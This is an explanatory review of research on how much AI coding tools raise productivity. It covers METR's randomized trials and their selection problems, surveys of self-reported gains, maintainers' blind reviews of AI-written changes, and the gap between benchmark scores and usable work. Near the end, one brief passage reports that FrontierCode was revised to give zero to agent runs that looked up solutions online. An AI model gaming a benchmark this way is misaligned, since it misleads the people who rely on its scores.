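Wittig and colleagues counted only the direction of each finding, so a 2% gain and a 50% gain both count as positive, and one paper can contribute several findings. They considered the studies too different for an average effect to mean much. Even for the time to finish a task, they think most results can be compared only by whether the time rose or fell. The same objection applies to the last column of the table above, because a conversion can't make a pull request equivalent to an email. The column is still useful for spotting results that only appear to disagree, such as 21% and 26%.

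### Novices and experts

Less experienced people often gain more from AI. Cui and colleagues found this among developers, and also found that junior developers were more likely to adopt Copilot. They cite the same pattern in customer support and in Noy and Zhang's 2023 writing experiment. If AI mainly supplies what beginners lack, such as standard solutions and the right phrase, experts have less to gain from it.

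Within software, the evidence that less experienced developers gain more from AI is more mixed than usually reported. In the web-server trial, the link between inexperience and larger gains could be due to chance (p = 0.06). At Google, the estimated gain was slightly larger for senior engineers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Michels and colleagues cite a McKinsey study in which less experienced developers were slower with AI than without it. Wittig and colleagues conclude that juniors seem to benefit more, but that findings for seniors range from larger gains to losses.

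Hours spent coding may matter more than rank. Freelancers who programmed for more hours a day gained more from Copilot. In the Google trial, the estimated gain was also larger for engineers who coded at least five hours a day, though the difference was far from statistically significant. Paradis and colleagues suggest that people who handle code all day are quicker at checking and editing what the AI writes.

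Novices who work faster with AI can also learn less. Shen and Tamkin's junior engineers saved a little time but understood less of the library afterwards, which would matter if they later had to fix the code without help. And novices don't always gain from AI. In a trial of 153 novices that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, using models from mid-2025, 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of laboratory work, against 6.6% of those without, a difference of about one person in groups of that size. The good results of AI models on written biology tests had suggested that they would help beginners in a laboratory much more.

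The sceptical argument depends mostly on results for experts, since a tool can bring a beginner up to an average pace without being nearly good enough to replace a specialist. On that reading, the modest results for experienced developers count for more than the large gains for beginners. But an expert may save almost no time with an assistant slightly worse than they are, and a lot with one slightly better. If the tools are improving quickly, small gains for experts in one year are a poor guide to their gains in the next.

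### The age of the tools

Several of the gains in the table come from outdated AI tools. Both the freelancers and the participants in Cui and colleagues' experiments used early versions of Copilot, which were not coding agents. The freelancers' version ran on Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021, and the other used GPT-3.5 (InfoQ, 2024), which has a time horizon of about half a minute.

Trials with current tools might show much larger gains, but the gains in the table don't rise with better models. METR's developers had far stronger AI than the freelancers of 2022, yet they slowed down. Differences in people, tasks and measurement between those trials must have outweighed several years of progress in the models. Michels and colleagues found no study that compared model generations while keeping the developers' experience and the difficulty of the tasks constant.

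*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) provides one partial comparison. It describes an experiment in which some participants programmed with GitHub Copilot and others with cartokit, a tool that lets people change a program by acting directly on what it displays. In July 2026, the researchers gave three of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It took about 7, 12 and 21 minutes, less than the participants with Copilot but more than those with cartokit. It needed a researcher's guidance on one task, and its times, unlike the participants', exclude writing the initial prompt. An agent's running time on three tasks is also weak evidence of how much of a person's day it would save.

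There is very little randomized evidence on the coding agents of 2026. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents early that year merged roughly 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, but the engineers weren't randomly assigned to use the tools.

A randomized trial is hard to keep going when the tool being tested is popular. Microsoft had to end its Copilot experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access too.

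## Measuring gains when people refuse to work without AI

METR ran into the same trouble when it repeated its 2025 trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025. The following February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the data so far in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that the results did not reliably show how much AI was helping.

Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including some that were small or recently started. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and the data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR again randomized tasks that the developers had described in advance, but it paid them $50 an hour, down from $150.

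| Group | Time change | Confidence interval | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The swing among the returning developers is better evidence that something had changed. Treated as independent estimates, +19% and −18% are about 2.3 standard errors apart on the log scale, although the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who didn't. In the meantime, coding agents, mainly Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had spread among open-source developers.

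Some people on social media presented the −18% as a finding that AI now makes developers 18% more productive. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects that METR did not claim this. After talking to participants, METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it considers the trial very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

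More developers than before refused to join METR's trial because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, even though METR would have paid them and let them choose their tasks. The trial therefore lacks many of the people who expected the most from AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. The share of tasks withheld is unknown, but METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of both developers and tasks, which would limit the distortion.

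Randomizing doesn't solve this problem, because tasks are randomized only after developers submit them. It makes the comparison fair for those tasks but doesn't account for the ones developers never submitted.

METR mostly blames rising expectations of AI for the refusals but accepts that the lower pay contributed. Because the pay and the tools changed together, nobody can tell how many of the developers who refused would have stayed for $150.

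Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after a coin flip assigned them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mainly gave up on the long ones, the tasks they did finish make work without AI look faster than it is, and AI's advantage looks too small.

Developers who ran agents also had trouble logging their hours, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose an agent runs for 40 minutes while the developer answers questions about another project. Logging all 40 minutes would make AI look slower than it was, while logging none would leave out the time she lost switching between tasks. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the trial sometimes compared completion times for work of unequal quality. METR considered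 these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

### How much could the withheld work hide?

A hypothetical developer has 100 hours of work, measured by how long it would take without AI. She submits 80 hours' worth to the trial, where AI cuts the time by 4%, and withholds the other 20 hours' worth, where AI would have cut it by 60%. With AI, the submitted work takes 76.8 hours and the withheld work takes 8, for a total of 84.8 hours. The true time saving is therefore about 15%, and her output per hour is 1.18 times the level without AI, whereas the trial's estimate would be 1.04 times.

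In general, if w is the share of work that developers withhold,

true time change = (1 − w) × change on submitted work + w × change on withheld work.

The next table keeps the submitted work at −4% and varies the other two inputs, which nobody has measured.

| Share withheld | Withheld work at −30% | Withheld work at −60% | Withheld work at −90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7% | −10% | −13% |
| 20% | −9% | −15% | −21% |
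| 40% | −14% | −26% | −38% |

The formula also limits how much withheld tasks can explain. Even if AI did the withheld 20% instantly, the developer would still need 76.8 hours, a change of −23%. For AI to have halved her total time, she would have to withhold almost half of her work and AI would have to do all of it instantly. So if AI had already doubled the output of the developers in the trial, a few withheld tasks would not be enough to explain the −4%. This calculation leaves out the developers who never joined, who may have gained far more.

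The saving on withheld tasks might be larger or smaller depending on how well developers can identify the tasks that suit AI. In the first trial, they overestimated the savings but could roughly tell where AI would help more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the second trial's public data, suggests the same. It estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% across all developers, by 12% on tasks where they had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The largest estimated saving for any single developer was 25%.

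TFD then makes a rough adjustment for selection. It assumes that the trial missed half of the tasks and half of the developers, that AI would have saved about seven percentage points more on the missing tasks, and that the missing developers resembled the one who had gained most. This gives an overall time saving of 20%. TFD chose inputs that favor large savings and doesn't present the result as a true correction. The estimate could still be too low, because it models the missing tasks on the submitted ones. A task that AI shortens from twenty hours to two has a time change of −90%, far beyond any change in that reanalysis.

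Developers' refusals to work without AI do not by themselves show a large productivity gain, because people also keep using tools that make work more pleasant. Kwa (2026), in a note that gives his own opinion and not METR's, treats the refusals as evidence in passing when he says that the gain was large enough for developers' preference for AI to rule out a randomized trial. Yet most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards, although AI had slowed the group down. A developer in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which could refer to speed, effort or both.

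The refusals weaken the sceptical argument in one respect. If AI made some developers five times faster, they would be among the least likely to take part, so a trial like this would probably miss their gains. A small measured effect is therefore weaker evidence against large gains than it would be if everyone had agreed to join.

### Other ways to run the study

METR has proposed several other designs, and each has drawbacks. The simplest is a shorter, more intense experiment, possibly with higher pay. A developer who wouldn't give up AI for months might do so for a week. But the better AI gets, the more such a trial costs. If AI cuts a 20-hour task to 2 hours, then at $150 an hour METR would pay $300 for each observation with AI and $3,000 for each one without. A short trial would also miss slow effects, such as code that turns out to be hard to maintain.

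METR could instead give everyone the same fixed task, as the Google and web-server trials did. Developers couldn't hold back any tasks, and their results would be easier to compare. But the trial would be less realistic, and realism is the main strength of METR's own trials.

Researchers could also randomize people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants would then have much less reason to withhold particular tasks. But recruitment would be harder, because everyone who joins risks losing AI altogether. The results would also be less precise, because METR would be comparing one half of the 57 developers with the other half, and developers might work at very different speeds regardless of AI.

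Some study designs don't require anyone to work without AI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests reusing task completion times that researchers recorded before people came to depend on AI, such as the human times for METR's time-horizon tasks. But those tasks are going out of date, and AI can now do them alone, so they are a poor measure of what people and AI achieve together.

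The same post suggests timing people with the current model and then with its successor. Few people would object to either condition, and the estimated cost per new model is only about $10,000 for 50 tasks of around an hour. This would measure progress from one model to the next but not the total gain over working without AI. The result might also overstate progress, because AI companies train new models on the sort of clear, easily checked tasks that such a test would use. The tasks also become less representative of people's work over time. Engineers used to spend a lot of time building basic parts of web pages, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely automated that work and they moved on to other things.

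Researchers can also study records of ordinary work. Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Claude Code to see whether such transcripts could replace a trial. In her note for METR (2026), she treats the estimated time savings as a soft upper bound on the true gain, partly because people give AI tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. Epoch AI has since applied her method to the public repository for OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. On a small but growing share of the days they contributed, individual contributors produced work that was estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI.

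Records like these include the heavy users who are missing from the trial. But they contain no work done without AI, so the comparison relies on an AI model's guess. METR also continues to test agents working alone, which doesn't depend on recruiting reluctant volunteers but leaves out the human share of the work.

Bowley doubts that anyone can still run an effective controlled experiment because, he says, everyone now uses AI. He adds that METR's trials always gave a narrow view of the industry, because they timed individual open-source contributors on single tasks, while teams write most commercial software. His first objection seems too strong for experiments that compare successive models, but it is hard to answer for any that need a group working without AI.

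### Speed gains and value gains

Even a perfect record of the time AI saves would not show how much more useful work people do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week on data analysis, which AI does not speed up. One week she does 36 hours of analysis and spends the other 4 getting an agent to build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken 120 hours by hand.

Without AI, she would have needed 36 + 120 = 156 hours to produce everything she produced that week. Her speed gain is 156 / 40 = 3.9, so she can truthfully say that AI made her almost four times as fast. But the dashboard isn't important to the project. If it is worth as much as 6 hours of analysis, her week is worth 42 hours of analysis instead of 40, a value gain of 1.05. If it is worth only 2 hours, the value gain is 0.95, and she would have done better not to use the agent.

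Staff at METR (2026) use the term *Cadillac task* for a task like the dashboard, which someone takes on only because AI has made it quick and which adds much less value than the speed gain suggests. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He also points out that such work must have some value if people choose sensibly. Someone who spends an hour with AI on a task that would take 25 hours by hand must expect the result to be worth at least an hour of normal work.

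METR distinguishes the time saved on *old tasks*, the work a person would do if AI didn't exist, from the time saved on *new tasks*, the work they choose once they have it. The researcher's gain on old tasks is 1, because AI doesn't help with analysis, and her gain on new tasks is 3.9. Under some simplifying assumptions,

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks.

The gain in value is at least as large as the gain on old tasks, because a person with AI can do the old work faster and spend the time saved on whatever is now most valuable. It is no larger than the gain on new tasks, because a person without AI could produce the same new work given enough extra hours, but would usually find something more valuable to do with them. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive both limits in *Formal Uplift*, using a model of someone who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks.

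The measures can differ widely even without a frivolous dashboard. In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day is the square root of (documents × pull requests), so she does best to split her time evenly. She completes 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day without AI, or 4 of each with it.

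- On the old tasks, AI cuts the time from 8 hours to 4 + 0.8 = 4.8, a gain of 8 / 4.8 ≈ 1.67.
- The value of the day rises from √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, a gain of about 2.24.
- The new tasks would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours without AI, a gain of 24 / 8 = 3.

One researcher could correctly calculate that AI had made this engineer 67% more productive, and another that it had made her 200% more productive.

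The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. METR's first trial is a reason to doubt that they know this. When they choose badly, the ordering can fail. For the researcher whose dashboard is worth only 2 hours, the value gain is 0.95, which is below her gain of 1 on old tasks.

This complicates the correction for withheld tasks in METR's second trial. Some developers said that agents had led them to attempt different kinds of tasks, ones that AI does well. If the withheld tasks were mostly of that kind, adding them back would give a better estimate of the speed gain on developers' current work but could overstate the extra value. The formula counts each task by the hours it would take without AI, so it would count the researcher's dashboard as 120 hours of work although it was worth 6. The trial may therefore have understated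 the gain in speed by much more than it understated the gain in what developers achieved.

### Asking people directly

A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI, and it can cover value as well as speed. METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs from February to April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who ran companies or managed staff.

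METR asked respondents one question about speed and three about value. For value, respondents estimated how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they could have produced without AI. An answer of one half to the last question would mean a gain of 2x.

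| Gain from AI | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed, around March 2026 | 3x |
| Value, around March 2026, across three questions | 1.4x to 2x |
| Value, March 2025, from memory | 1.3x |
| Value, March 2026, same wording | 2x |
| Value, March 2027, forecast | 2.5x |

A median speed gain of 3x means tasks take 67% less time, a far larger reduction than any in METR's trials. Respondents reported smaller gains in value than in speed, as METR had expected, since people take on less valuable tasks when AI makes them quick to do. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Respondents may have found it hard to distinguish speed from value.

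METR gives several reasons to be cautious about the answers on value, which, if accurate, would be a serious problem for the claim that skilled users gain little from AI. It recruited whoever it could find through GitHub, university directories, its own contacts and X, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. The answers were also inconsistent, because the question about the fraction of value was supposed to give roughly the same gain as the one about time and did not.

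The survey respondents' recalled gain of 1.3x for March 2025 is also a reason for caution. That month fell in the middle of METR's first trial, in which developers estimated that AI sped them up by about 1.25x when it actually slowed them down. The respondents are different people doing different work, so their estimate could be correct, but it is also what one would expect if they were making the same mistake.

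Respondents gave both the 1.3x figure for last year and the current 2x figure in one sitting, so the growth between them may also be unreliable. A constant exaggeration would cancel out, but anyone who believes that AI has improved a lot in a year will naturally put last year's figure lower, whatever they would have said at the time. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecast of 2.5x matches what they report in 2027.

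METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They might know how badly people misjudged AI in the first trial and have corrected for it. They might also have overcorrected, or do work that AI suits less well. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation, which would mean the other respondents' answers are too high.

METR then examined the seven people who had claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work that two of them had done with AI, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. Two others described feats that did not fit METR's sense of what agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspects the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The last two had given too little detail to judge. METR confirmed none of the seven claims, but these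 people make up only 2% of the sample, so the check is little help in judging the typical answer of 2x.

The median respondent to the survey also claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which sounds consistent with a large gain. METR gives this figure little weight because Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries, and some people named sums larger than their entire estimated pay. Employees' willingness to pay is also a poor measure of AI's value when most of the benefit goes to their employer. In a future survey, METR would consider actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, to give people a reason to answer carefully.

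Surveys have generally found larger gains than field experiments. Exaggeration could explain the gap, but so could better tools, since most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later, when agents were much better. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that surveyed and measured the same people on the same outcome. There is no reliable way to tell how much of the 2x is real. METR considers averages that high plausible, but thinks respondents might give lower figures if they thought for longer. It recommends that AI companies ask managers or people who study productivity, who may judge a colleague's gain more soberly than the colleague does.

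### METR's results since the survey

METR's *Notes*, a running list of its less polished research, listed no new developer trial as of 16 November 2026. METR's more recent estimates are based on AI companies' output. In July, Kwa used a reported eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic to argue that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what a researcher there accomplishes. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa himself says one way he could be wrong is if the added code is barely useful.

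METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, looks at how quickly the company's models improve. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the models' benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Staff using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered those estimates very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into answering informal polls and because a gain for individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

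## Why high benchmark scores can coexist with small gains

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in METR's 2025 trial, could complete about half of the benchmark tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Many of the developers' own tasks took about that long, yet having access to AI slowed them down. If a tool can do half of such tasks alone, it's odd that it didn't save the developers any time.

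METR has twice had people judge whether a project would accept code written by AI agents, which is a higher standard than passing a set of tests.

### Working code that nobody would merge

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* describes a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent working alone on 18 issues from two of the trial's repositories. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent couldn't see the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions. Its code passed all of those tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

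METR's staff manually reviewed one AI attempt at each of 15 issues and found none that a project could merge as it stood. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring the code up to standard, and 26 minutes for the four attempts that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Share of the 11 attempts that failed the tests | Share of the 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
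| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three of these five problems. One task was to write a function that slices text without cutting a compound emoji in half. The agent's function did exactly what the maintainer's did. But the agent had written too few tests and too little documentation, broken the formatting rules, and written its own code for a step the project already had a function for. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

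Fifteen attempts are very few, and the repair times are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects. Both repositories are also mature and strict. Still, a 38% pass rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is about what you would expect from the model's time horizon. The core logic of the trial's tasks was therefore probably no harder for AI than that of benchmark tasks, so the slowdown probably has another cause.

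### A blind review by maintainers

METR (2026) followed this up in March with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. It counts an issue as solved if the code passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in some human-written changes and didn't tell the maintainers which were which. After correcting for noise, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

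The correction is needed because maintainers are inconsistent. When METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its corrected score is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%, meaning that its code is accepted half as often as the previously merged human code. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores with the correction and 35 points below without it.

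Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI code as often as they reject good human code. The 68% is also uncertain, and METR's margins of error don't include that uncertainty. With 47 changes, sampling error alone gives a range of about 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could mean a corrected score of 42% to 62%. This uncertainty is too small to account for all of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions.

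METR says the study does not show a fundamental limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. An agent that ignored a project's naming rules might well fix that quickly if told, and METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The review conditions were also artificial, in ways that could have both hurt and helped the models. Maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which had been a problem in nearly every attempt in August.

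The human solutions to the August tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March sample. This difference in size may be why maintainers would accept about half of the test-passing changes in the March study while METR's staff accepted nothing in the August one, although the reviewers and models also differed.

METR also calculated time horizons from the maintainers' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant getting the maintainers' approval. Neither figure is precise, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

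People disagree about whether the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but if only the best model at each release date is counted, the difference shrinks to 4 points and could easily be chance. Using the same data, the blog Entropic Thoughts found that a flat line predicted the later acceptance rates better than a rising one, and concluded that models hadn't become better at programming for over a year. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that many users noticed a jump with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out too late for the study.

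Five models are too few to support the blog's conclusion. Acceptance rates also don't capture improvements in changes that are still rejected. The acceptance rate barely moved between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many more of the rejected changes from Opus 4 worked and fell short only on code quality. Those changes take less time to fix, and whether AI saves time depends heavily on how long the fixes take.

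### When handing over a task pays

Suppose a developer gives a whole task to an agent, does something else while it runs, and fixes whatever comes back. She saves time only if

instructing + checking + repairing < doing the task by hand.

With METR's rough figures from August, the task takes 78 minutes by hand and the repair takes 42, so she saves time only if instructing and checking take less than 36 minutes. If she spends 10 minutes describing the task and 25 reading the result, she saves one minute. This table shows the time change for other values.

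| Repair time | 15 minutes to instruct and check | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 minutes | −27% | −8% | +18% |
| 26 minutes | −47% | −28% | −3% |
| 10 minutes | −68% | −49% | −23% |
| None | −81% | −62% | −36% |

In the middle column, her output per hour rises from 1.08 times the level without AI to 2.6 times as repairs disappear. Yet a test-based benchmark might hardly register the improvement if the repairs were to documentation and style, which the tests don't cover. The reverse can happen too. A model can pass many more tests while its users still spend as long as before reading and tidying its code. (The +18% looks like the slowdown in METR's trial, but the developers there mostly worked alongside the AI and didn't hand over whole tasks, so the match means little.)

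If the result is bad enough, it's quicker to throw it away and start again. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, analysed several workflows of this kind for OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. In one, an expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the job by hand if the draft isn't good enough. With p as the chance that the draft is good enough,

expected time = drafting + review + (1 − p) × time by hand.

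*Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates how much GPT-5 raises an expert's output. A task takes an expert 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing a draft takes 109. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert does the task by hand the other 61% of the time, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, so output per hour is 404 / 360 ≈ 1.12 times the level without AI. If the expert could instead repair every bad draft instantly, output per hour would be 404 / 113.5 ≈ 3.56 times that level. The true figure lies between the two and depends on how long repairs take, which *GDPval* didn't measure.

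By the same formula, trying the model saves time on average only if p is above 113.5 / 404, or about 28%. Even a perfect model that answered instantly couldn't raise output per hour to more than 3.7 times the expert's unaided rate unless the expert reviewed its work faster. These calculations leave out the time it takes to write the instructions. *GDPval*'s tasks come with everything the model needs to know, but at work, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, it often takes effort to find out what the task is.

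Experts can choose to check less, but Joel Becker, who led METR's trial, suggested in a 2025 talk (*Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*) that models may need to be right 95 to 99% of the time before developers will accept their code without much checking. He offered this as a possible explanation and hasn't measured it. If he is right, going from 50% to 80% reliability leaves most of the checking in place, and developers will skip most of it only once reliability reaches 95 to 99%.

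Checking less lets more mistakes through. In an example from the formal model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the share of errors caught is 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where s is the effort spent on checking and α sets how well that effort works. With α at 1, one unit of effort catches 67% of errors, two units catch 80%, and catching 90% takes four and a half. The numbers are illustrative, but the diminishing returns are realistic enough, and they tempt people to stop checking early. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes from real projects in which agents had tried to make software faster or more efficient, and found that nine brought no significant improvement or made performance worse.

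Sometimes a colleague has to do the checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that they were less willing to accept AI-written changes without an explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed the automatic checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 reviewers rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. A trial that times only the developer would miss the extra work for reviewers.

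### Four explanations for the gap

Four explanations could account for the gap between benchmarks and gains at work, and more than one may be true.

The first explanation is that AI lacks an ability the work requires, perhaps reliability, a sense of what a project's maintainers want, or the capacity to keep track of a long task. Becker gives the example of two linked tasks, A and B, where AI can do A faster than a person but can't do B. If B depends on knowing how A was done, the person has to study the AI's work before starting B, and may be better off doing both tasks herself. In that case, the AI's success on A, which a benchmark would record, saves her no time.

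People may not have learned to use the ability that models already have. When Patwardhan and colleagues added instructions telling GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including by looking at images of the finished files, graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, so most files still had them. METR's trial didn't show developers improving much with practice, and Becker considers the evidence on their skill with the tools unclear.

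The merge studies are good evidence for a third explanation, that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Some tests are too weak even to show that code works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit that strengthened the tests on SWE-bench and found 345 incorrect changes that had passed the original tests. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because they increasingly depended on how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

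METR's benchmark times also come from people who are new to the task, which makes AI look more useful than it would be to an expert on the project. If instructing the agent and checking and repairing its work take an hour in total, someone who would need 78 minutes by hand saves 23% of her time. A maintainer who would need only 40 minutes takes 50% longer with the agent, unless his knowledge also makes him much quicker at checking and repairing.

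This third explanation overlaps with the first. Leaving documentation and style out of a benchmark doesn't explain why the agents did them badly. Training may be part of the reason. METR points out that developers often train AI models with rewards that a computer can calculate, such as passing tests, which would favour the same skills that benchmarks score. If so, the weakness might go away once AI models can reliably judge the messier parts of the work and reward those too.

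Finally, productivity studies may miss real gains. METR's second trial lost many of the developers and tasks that probably stood to gain most. Whether code can be merged into a strict project is also a poor guide to work elsewhere. One comment in *Are LLMs not getting better?* describes accepting every pull request on a one-person project and fixing problems later, because that is faster. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub and found that 71% were merged, far more than METR's reviews would suggest. For GitHub Copilot, the figure was only 43%. People choose which tasks to give an agent and can repair the result before merging it, so the 71% doesn't mean that the agents' first drafts were acceptable. Epoch AI's estimates for the Codex repository are based on 7,524 merged pull requests, so they leave out any that were not merged.

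These explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| AI lacks an ability | Practised users give clear instructions and several rounds of feedback, and the code still needs long repairs |
| Users haven't learned to use AI | On the same tasks with the same model, practised users save far more time than beginners, who catch up after training |
| Benchmarks measure the wrong thing | As models change, time saved at work follows repair times or maintainers' decisions much more closely than test scores |
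| Studies miss the gain | Measured gains jump once a study includes the heavy users and the tasks they had held back |

A trial could test the first three together if it separately recorded the minutes spent on instructing, checking and repairing, and gave some developers training and others a newer model. If training reduced repairs, the problem was the developers' skill, but if only the newer model reduced them, the older model probably lacked a needed capability. METR has suggested a related study that would compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished change, including review.

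So far, the evidence most strongly supports the claim that test-based benchmarks overstate how much usable work an agent produces. The evidence is much weaker on whether the cause is missing abilities or poor instructions, because nobody in either METR study could send the work back to the agent for revision.

### Mergeability with 2026 models

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's blind review with models from 2026. The nearest thing is FrontierCode, a benchmark that Lu, Pan and colleagues published in June (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also defined which flaws would make them refuse a change, such as a bug or edits to unrelated files. A solution with any of these flaws scores zero, and the rest get a quality score.

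Claude Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Those figures imply roughly 87% on the easiest 50, so the result depends heavily on which tasks are counted. In one task, the model had to route every warning message in a program through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but if anyone later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer counted this as a reason to refuse the change.

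So at least one of the best models of mid-2026 still often fell short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks. This doesn't settle whether it lacked an ability, since it again had to work without feedback, though it did have the project's guidelines on testing and style. Cognition, which made FrontierCode, sells a coding agent and so has an interest in how people measure such tools. It has since revised the benchmark. One revision gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, and Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

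The scores can't be used in the handing-over model because they don't include repair times. A solution that scores zero might need two minutes of repair, as the warning messages probably would, or it might need a complete rewrite.

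## Counting what software teams produce with AI

Software companies record every change their developers make, so researchers can count work after people have repaired and merged it. Nobody has to give up AI for such a study, and the data can cover thousands of developers for years. But developers choose whether to use AI, so researchers have to estimate what the users would have produced without it.

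The selection effect can be large. At one company, the early adopters were submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using AI. Researchers therefore compare changes in output, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting AI, while colleagues who haven't adopted it go from 10 to 11. Her output rose by 30% and theirs by 10%, so the method estimates that AI raised her output by about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 = 1.18). That estimate is correct only if her output would also have risen by 10% without AI. If she adopted AI in the month she started a busy new project, the estimate also includes any extra output due to the project.

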